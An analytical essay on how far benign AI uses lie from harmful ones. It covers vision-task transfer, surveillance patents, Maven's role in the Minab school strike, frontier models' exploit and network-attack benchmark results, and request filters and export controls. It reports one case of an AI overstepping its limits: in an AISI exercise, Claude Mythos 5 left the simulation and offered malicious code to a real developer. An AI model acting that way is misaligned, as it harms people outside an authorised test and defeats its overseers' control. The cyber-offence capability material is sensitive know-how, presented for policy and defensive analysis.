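$$D_{s \to t} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[L_t\big(D_\theta(E_s(I)),\, f_t(I)\big)\right]$$

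$E_s(I)$ is the source encoder's summary of image *I*, $f_t(I)$ is the correct answer to the new task, and $L_t$ measures the error. The new decoder was trained on 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks. Zamir and colleagues deliberately kept the decoder small and its data limited, because a large one with plenty of examples might have learned the task regardless of what the summary contained. If the small decoder did well, the source encoder had already extracted the information needed for the new task.

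Errors in estimating depth and errors in naming a room have no common unit, so the team could not average them. Instead, for each new task, they counted how often one source beat another on the same test images and turned those counts into a ranking. Because the main experiments fixed the amount of data at 16,000 images and compared quality, the ranking shows which source is nearest to each task, but not exactly how many images each source would save.

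Finally, an optimisation program chose which tasks to train in full and which to derive from others. Zamir and colleagues found they could solve ten tasks with about two thirds less labelled data than separate training would need, at nearly the same performance. Such a saving could arise if, for example, two tasks used 120,000 images each and the other eight used 16,000 each, for a total of 368,000 images instead of 1.2 million.

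One surprising result was that transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to surface normals. A surface normal is the direction in which a surface faces, and it can be calculated from depth with basic calculus, so one would expect depth to be a good starting point for learning normals. The distance between visual tasks therefore depends on the direction of transfer, as it did between Spanish and Portuguese, and a person's sense of which tasks are close can be wrong. The results depended on the networks and images the team used, but not heavily. When the team checked the rankings of source tasks on two other well-known image collections, the rank correlations were 0.857 and 0.823.

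The experiment took about 3,000 transfer networks and nearly 48,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, so later researchers looked for a method that needed less computing. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares the internal features of already trained networks instead of training transfer networks, and finds that the similarity is meaningfully related to how well transfer works. According to a survey, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this method is orders of magnitude faster. But the similarity between two sets of features is the same in both directions, so by itself it can't reproduce an asymmetry like the one between depth and normals.

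The survey also points out that most vision models are now built from a network already trained on a large collection of images. This reduces the work everyone has to do for many tasks, so training on any particular source task first saves less.

None of the 26 tasks in *Taskonomy* involves recognising or following a person, so the paper gives no figure for the distance from road safety to surveillance. Its method would give an uninformative figure, because finding a person is the same task in both. With nothing new to learn, the share of data saved would be 1.

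The images may change, however. A car's camera looks along a street, while an aircraft's looks down from a great height, perhaps through cloud. Zamir and colleagues treat a change of input as a separate problem from a change of task, but it can still require new labelled images. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Pentagon data on Maven, the US military's main targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The data became public in 2024, and the software has probably improved since, but they show that a skill that is the same in principle can still work badly in a new setting.

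### Research papers and surveillance patents

In a study that *Nature* published in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced vision research into patents. They collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, reports that the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most such papers.

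The team also read and coded a random sample of 100 papers and patents by hand, and found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, published by 404 Media, explains that they did this by hand partly because the field's vocabulary makes automatic sorting difficult. "Object detection" can mean finding chairs or finding people, and papers often call people "objects" even when the method is specifically for them. Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, thinks this makes it easier for researchers to ignore what their methods might do to people.

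The word "object" also has an innocent technical origin, since one detector can handle chairs, cars and people as categories in a single list. As a result, a reader can't tell from the word how close a paper comes to watching people.

The two percentages are so high that sampling error, about six or seven points either way if each comes from 100 documents, would make little difference. The breadth of the category is a bigger problem. Data about humans include body parts, people going about everyday activities, and "human spaces" such as homes, streets and offices. A system that stops a car from hitting a child therefore counts, and the photographs of rooms in *Taskonomy* might count as well. The figures show that vision research is mostly about people and their surroundings, not that 90 per cent of it is for spying on them. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, which grows as a field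 grows, so it does not by itself show that a larger share of research led to surveillance.

Patents are also weak evidence of use. A company may patent an invention it never builds, and has good reason to list every application its lawyers can think of. A patent may also cite earlier work without depending on it. Patents miss some uses too, because police forces and armies can use unpatented software, and secret systems leave no public record. The study does establish that inventors have repeatedly connected published vision research with surveillance, but it doesn't show how much money, data or effort each connection took, and a measure of distance would need that information.

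### Maven and the war in Iran

If the skill is the same and adapting it takes little effort, the small-step argument depends on its third premise, that there are no barriers outside the model. For perception there are several, because someone who wants to use a recognition system to harm a person also needs sensors in the right place, a database that links what they record to a name or a military purpose, the authority or power to act, a decision to do so, and the physical means. The US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is a test of these barriers for an actor that already had most of what it needed.

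The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts using computer vision. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, a much larger system in which image recognition is only one part. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can, for example, ask for a list of missile batteries, rank them by importance, and choose a unit and a weapon to attack them, using one program instead of eight or nine. The military added Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

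*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By the White House's count, the US military struck over 13,000 in the first 38 days. These totals do not measure how much Maven contributed, because nobody knows how many targets the same forces would have hit without it.

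On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on what had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and US databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Builders had apparently finished walling the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

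Officials and journalists have disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology probably had not caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. By this account, the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that US Central Command had kept for decades, and human analysts had failed to notice or record that part of it had become a school. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that blamed haste. Three sources had told CNN that the military ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

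In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They identified bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven as failures. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, although it is unclear why.

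According to Torpey, Palantir replied that others were responsible for the quality of the data and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. This doesn't really contradict the officials, because software can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, whether or not anyone had asked Palantir for it before.

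The evidence on all sides comes largely from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission found that US forces' failure to do everything feasible to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". President Trump at first blamed Iran, and Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility.

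None of these accounts blames a computer-vision model for mistaking a school for a barracks. The error was in a database before Maven processed it. The image recognition that helps an army find targets could also have helped it see that this one was a school, but even a better detector of people or buildings would not have corrected the error unless somebody had used it to check. Albergotti notes that the military already has software that compares satellite images of a site to look for changes, though it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts hope an automatic check against services like Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

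### Which barriers AI lowered

Computer vision let the United States military use more of the imagery it collects, since drones record far more video than analysts have time to watch. AI did not supply the satellites, drones or missiles themselves, so computer vision lowers the sensor barrier only for those who already have sensors.

Maven had a mixed effect on the database barrier. It brought together records that officers once had to look up separately, which made the information easier to act on but no more accurate. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

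Formal authority stayed with people. CSIS notes that US policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. A supplier's refusal was only a small obstacle in this case. Klare reports that the government barred Anthropic from military work because the company would not work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others instead.

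The decision to act changed the most. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that approval could become a formality if people simply accept the machine's recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias.

Speed matters because it affects both the number of strikes and the quality of each check. If forces consider *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and review catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken strikes is:

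$$M = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

In an invented case, 1 per cent of the targets on a list are wrong. If the list has 100 targets and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.2. If it has 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers catch only half the errors, the expected number is 5. That is 25 times as many mistaken strikes from ten times as many targets, with no change in the list's accuracy.

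Staff cuts also weakened review. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent over several years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch. A military with the same software but more reviewers, or a slower opening to the war, might have caught the error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this error if it merely copies existing procedures. He wants militaries to request tools that prevent civilian harm, which they rarely do, and to assess the effects of their strikes afterwards.

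The United States was therefore already a short distance from a single mistaken strike before Maven, and AI mainly reduced the effort of striking on a very large scale. Other actors face different barriers. A private person who wants to follow someone around a city can download recognition software but has no network of cameras, although photographs on public websites may supply a partial database of faces. A police force that already runs the cameras and holds everyone's identity photographs may lack only the software, so its step from managing traffic to tracking individuals is small.

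Export rules have tended to focus on the software. The US restricted exports of certain imagery-analysis programs in 2020, and there were later proposals to add facial recognition to the controls. But a police force like this one could probably find adequate software elsewhere, so a domestic law on who may search the photographs, and for what purpose, would be a greater obstacle.

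## Cybersecurity: from finding a flaw to exploiting it

Attacking a computer network and defending it both consist almost entirely of work with software, whereas tracking a crowd requires cameras and growing a virus requires a laboratory. In cybersecurity, the distance from benign to harmful use therefore depends more on what the model can do and who is allowed to use it.

### From reading code to a complete intrusion

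An attack usually goes through four stages. Someone reads a program to understand what it does, then looks for a vulnerability. Next they prove that the flaw can be abused, first by making the program misbehave and then, if possible, by building a working exploit. A complete intrusion joins many such steps, from the first access to a network to whatever the attacker wants from it. Defenders need the skills for every stage:

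| Stage | Who needs the skill for defence | What an attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Programmers, and anyone who inherits old software | A flaw to use |
| Finding a vulnerability | Maintainers (the people who look after a program) and paid bug hunters | A way to use the flaw |
| Building an exploit | Maintainers deciding what to fix first, and testers checking that a fix works | A target that still has the flaw, and a way past its other defences |
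| Complete intrusion | Security firms that owners hire to attack their own networks | A way to escape notice and to gain from the attack |

Probing a system for flaws can be defence or attack, depending on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. AISI used frontier models to probe its own cloud systems for weak settings, and found some. The methods that took the most human effort gave the most useful results. The exercise also showed what AISI's monitoring would detect.

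An authorized test can also affect people outside it. In one AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and offered malicious code to a real software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

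Anthropic then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits that worked, but only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its protections. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. In March it concluded that defenders had the advantage, but thought this was unlikely to last very long.

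About a month later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for which it had turned the exercise into a standard test. The model made 250 attempts, five on each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it produced working exploits 181 times (72 per cent) and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits in about 1 per cent of attempts at most.

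The 72 per cent is a share of attempts, and almost every success used the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model identified these two as the most promising wherever it started. Anthropic also ran the test without them. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

Mythos Preview had about 90 times as many successes but could exploit only four times as many flaws. An attacker will care more about the increase in successes, since one reliable flaw may be enough. The increase in exploitable flaws is a better guide to how many more flaws a defender has to treat as urgent.

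Like the earlier exercise, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a compromised web page can do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two newer benchmarks built by academic teams. They cover more software, and one of them keeps standard protections on. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run code of its choice. No other model did this with the standard tools, though one did it twice with specially built tools.

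The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has the protections switched off but includes 898 flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, with two hours for each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview's success rate was 17.5 per cent, but many of the flaws may not permit this kind of exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assumes, based on the developers' estimate, that about 584 do, which would put the rate at 27 per cent.

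Anthropic ran its own models on these tests, although ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts. The flaws were already public, so a model might also have remembered published exploits, and Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to some in other work. Another test used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 became public after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have remembered them. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed at all 12 in simulation, though the sample is small.

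It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. Epoch had no equally demanding benchmark for discovery, so it counted the vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

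These organisations were taking part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model and up to $100 million in credits. They might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models.

Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support this suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much more advanced than the earlier tools.

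The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in tests by XBOW, a security company. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 flaws out of 100, for example, Mythos Preview would have missed 29. But XBOW also found that giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better, at lower cost. It rated Mythos Preview lower on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

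A defender looking for flaws could often make up for a weaker model by searching longer. Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's practical advantage lay in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. It attributes the fewer false alarms partly to the model's ability to exploit flaws, because a model that can build an exploit can check that a suspected flaw is real.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

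AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry an attack through from one machine to the next. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first results for Mythos Preview, and later reports add a newer version of it and several other models:

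| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
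| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If an attack has *n* independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, the chance of completing it is:

$$P = p^n$$

In this simplified model, completing 3 attacks in 10 on The Last Ones requires a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and completing 6 in 10 requires 98.4 per cent, so raising the success rate per step by about two percentage points doubles the number of complete attacks.

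Zero Energy is a much harder test. AISI built it with stronger security controls and, unlike in The Last Ones, planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Prices for adapting models often leave out the cost of failed attempts, but here there were none, since all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded.

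But no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off safeguards that would be on for ordinary customers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still called the result a "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

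The older ranges were even easier. A model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders alerted by an alarm may stop the attack before it finishes. The ranges are therefore good evidence about small, poorly defended networks but weak evidence about well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task that a model can finish, measured by how long a human expert would take. In its setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. If this length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

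$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months in November 2025 and lowered the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 at the first rate and about 94 at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had gone well beyond both trends. AISI could not say how far, because its longest task was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

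A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that the doubling time had been 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the study, Opus 4.6 completed tasks of about three hours half the time.

### What a person gains

Unlike the biology trials, none of these tests compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. The closest evidence for Mythos Preview is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They do not say how many such requests failed, and engineers at an AI company are far from typical novices. A proper trial could give both groups software set aside for the purpose and count each group's working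 exploits.

Still, scores for models working alone are probably a better guide to uplift in cybersecurity than in biology. Novices in the Massachusetts laboratory had to ask the right questions, judge the answers and then do the physical work themselves. A model that can complete a whole simulated attack from one instruction gives its user far fewer chances to make a mistake. If the user's unaided success rate on a task is *H* and the model's success rate alone is *A*, uplift in percentage points should then be close to *A* − *H*. For a novice attempting something like Zero Energy, *H* is presumably close to zero.

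This estimate would overstate the gain for a real attacker, who also has to get access to a target, avoid being caught and profit from the intrusion. It would also be of little use for judging the gain for experts, for whom *H* is higher but who could direct a model to harder targets than it could manage alone.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws. If so, any developer that makes a model good enough at programming will also make it good at hacking, even without intending to.

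A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. The task suits this method well because there is plenty of free software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had tools for training coding agents and a stock of security tests. The model's scores also rose more in cybersecurity than in most other fields, as one would expect if Anthropic had focused on it. This evidence is circumstantial and comes from people who have not seen the training data.

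The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A developer might include security exercises among thousands of ordinary programming tasks without "explicitly" training a model to hack. Moonshot found such exercises in the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A sudden jump in exploit scores isn't strong evidence for direct training, because a general improvement in careful work could also produce it. Small gains in reliability at each step lead to many more complete attacks. Suppose an exploit takes 30 independent steps of equal difficulty. A model that succeeds at each step 85 per cent of the time will finish less than 1 per cent of its exploits, while one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time will finish about 74 per cent.

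Some evidence suggests a general improvement. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into an index of overall ability, and its models' progress on that index sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 in the period leading to Mythos Preview, depending on where one divides the earlier trend from the later one. Anthropic attributes the speedup to human research advances that it has not described publicly.

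Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within weeks that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview. A gap then reappeared in AISI's results for the later version of Mythos Preview and on harder benchmarks. Similar scores don't show why the models improved, because both models could have become better programmers or both companies could have added similar security training. AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview likewise show that the model's hacking improved between versions, but not why.

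The most direct evidence would be a list of the tasks Anthropic used in training, with the share devoted to security. Scores from regular points during training would also help: if hacking scores rose in step with ordinary programming scores, that would favour Anthropic's account, while a jump soon after security tasks were added would favour the rival account. The best test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would get other programming tasks in place of the security ones. The difference between their exploit scores, divided by the total gain over the previous model, would be the share of the gain due to direct training. Moonshot's comparison was a rough version of this test, and it suggested that direct training explained only a small part of the gain.

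The answer affects how far harmful uses lie from benign ones. If the skill comes with general ability, a developer can't leave it out without making the model a worse programmer. If it needs direct training, a developer can leave it out, but somebody with a capable open-weight model might add it for much less than it costs to build a new model. OpenAI had little success when it tried to add the skill to gpt-oss in 2025, but newer open-weight models are much better at the long tasks that gpt-oss failed at.

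### Sorting requests

Developers can't easily remove the skill, so they try to control what people use it for. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview divides requests into three categories. Prohibited uses, such as developing a computer worm, rarely have a benign purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as building an exploit, have some benign purposes but could do serious harm. Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are often benign. Small classifiers called probes monitor the model for signs of each category.

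Anthropic monitored these categories but did not block them for the vetted partners who first received Mythos Preview. It planned to block all prohibited uses and many or most high-risk dual uses in models on general release. It later sold the same generation of model in two forms. Fable 5 is generally available and has built-in safety classifiers, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is available only by invitation, for defensive work.

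The middle category is the hardest, because a maintainer and an attacker may send exactly the same request. Suppose *x* is a request. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it comes from an attacker:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid x)}{P(\text{defender} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{attacker})}{P(x \mid \text{defender})} \times \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}$$

For a worm, the first fraction on the right is large because defenders seldom ask for one. For an exploit, it may be close to 1, in which case the request is almost no evidence of whether an attacker or a defender sent it. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit and 10 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of these requests but can't tell the senders apart would stop 9 attackers and 891 defenders.

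Checking who the users are changes the second fraction instead. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for exemption from some of the blocks, so the company can block more strictly for everyone else. As with other credentials, volunteers who maintain important software may find it harder than security firms to prove they are legitimate.

If a developer blocks the search for vulnerabilities, defenders lose the means of finding their own flaws. If it allows the search but blocks exploits, defenders still lose a good way of telling real flaws from false alarms. At curl, one report in five was a real vulnerability, so maintainers had to examine an average of five reports to find one. If demonstrating the exploit raised that share to four in five, they would need to examine an average of 1.25.

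Defenders also need exploits to decide what to fix first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that used Mythos Preview, found that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose which minor flaws deserved attention. A filter on exploits would have hidden those combinations. It would interfere less with other defensive work, such as sorting duplicate reports, drafting fixes and reviewing code changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend these tasks to people who have only ordinary models.

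In return for these losses, a filter on a closed model gives only temporary protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of the open-weight models, which were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. AISI cautioned that the lag might change after the large jumps of April 2026. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro's results were similar to those of a closed model from June, which suggests that the lag did not grow much.

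### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast people can fix what models find. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in the next version of Firefox. But Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes how Mozilla had to bring in several engineering teams and treat the reports much like a security emergency. Many open-source projects have only a few people and no security staff.

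Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers fixed them. In April 2026, after about a month of searching, Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, and that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, though some of the vulnerabilities may have been less serious than the model rated them.

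The figure of 1 per cent makes maintainers look slower than they were, because many of the flaws had probably not reached them yet. Anthropic had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid flooding maintainers. The figure reflects a shortage of people throughout the process, including at Anthropic.

A standard result about queues shows what it would take to keep up. If maintainers receive λ genuine reports a week and take *W* weeks on average to fix each one, the number of known but unfixed flaws settles at:

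$$L = \lambda W$$

Finding more flaws improves security only if somebody fixes them before an attacker finds them. A project that receives 4 reports a week and takes an average of 5 weeks to close each one will have about 20 open. If AI raises the number to 40 a week, the project will have to cut the average time to half a week to stay at 20, and at its old pace it will have about 200 open. A small team with ten times the work is more likely to slow down, and then the backlog will keep growing.

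Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, between reporting a flaw to a maintainer and publishing the details. That is slightly longer than the shortest lag AISI measured between closed and open-weight models. If only the best closed model could find a flaw in April, an open-weight model might therefore be able to find it before the 135 days were over.

A published fix protects only those who install it. Attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn that information into an exploit much faster than the days or weeks a skilled researcher used to need. They advise software companies to release fixes sooner and users to install them automatically. Updating is harder for hospitals and factories, which may be unable to stop their machines or may depend on equipment its maker no longer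 supports.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software to see what breaks. Fuzzers are now a routine part of defence, though people once worried they would mainly help attackers. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds faults and leaves the exploit to a human expert, while the newest models can do both. Defenders can also test their own software before releasing it, an advantage that better models won't remove. This will help new programs more than old ones already in use.

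## How export-control law tells civilian from military technology

AI companies that sort requests by their likely purpose face a problem that governments have long had with exports. Export controls are laws that restrict what goods, software and information people may send abroad. Most exports don't need a licence. For those that do, officials consider the item, the destination and the buyer before granting one.

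In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, explains that Commerce has to give more weight to economic effects than State, so a company may care a great deal about which department its product falls under.

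Governments coordinate their lists through international groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 42 member countries in 2020, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Each member decides how to apply what the group agrees. The European Union's *List of Dual-Use Items* combines Wassenaar's entries with others on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in ten categories that run from nuclear materials to aerospace.

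### Five tests

A control list describes items by their technical features, and most entries also cover related software and "technology". In this area of law, technology means information, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical help from a person. Each test that sorts these items depends on a different kind of separability:

| Test | What needs a licence | The test works only if |
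|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Items that reach a stated level of performance | Military users need more of some measurable quality than civilians do |
| "Specially designed" | Software designed or modified for developing, making or using a listed item | Software for the listed item differs from software for other things |
| "Required" | Information needed to reach the controlled level of performance | Officials can tell this information from general know-how |
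| Public-domain and basic-research exemptions | Nothing; they exempt published information and basic science | Dangerous knowledge is unpublished, and basic science is far from a weapon |
| End-use control | Any item, listed or not, that is going to a forbidden use or user | Exporters can tell harmful users from harmless ones |

The "required" test can restrict trade even when civilian and military knowledge overlap. An older version of the EU list, reproduced by EU Monitor, keeps required technology under control even if people can also use it to make unlisted goods.

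The exemptions are based on marginal risk, since requiring a licence for something everyone can already read would achieve little. That reasoning is less convincing when the hard part is finding the right source or combining scattered facts, as it may have been for some novices in the computer-based biology trial.

End-use controls on unlisted items, often called catch-all controls, generally apply only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the means of delivering them, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

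### An algorithm, a training set and a trained model

In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how these tests apply to AI. No general rule exempts AI. An algorithm, a training set or a model could each count as software or as technology, but each needs a licence only if it is on a list, has the required connection to a listed item, or is being exported for a forbidden end use.

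Basic machine-learning algorithms can usually be exported without a licence. The same method can train a model to sort parcels or to guide a missile, so it is hard to argue that the missile requires that particular method. Brockmann thinks this holds even if the finished model would need a licence. Most such algorithms are also public, which exempts them from control.

Training data is harder to classify. Raw images have no obvious purpose, but people then select, label and add to them with a goal in mind. Brockmann suggests that officials look for this growing "intentionality". For example, labels that sort thousands of radar recordings by type of enemy aircraft are good evidence of what the data is for.

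A trained model's weights reflect these choices. Officials can ask whether the model gives a listed weapon a function or level of performance that the weapon would otherwise lack. This is often easier to determine because many arms manufacturers collect and label their own data or commission a private dataset, which leaves a record connecting the model to the weapon.

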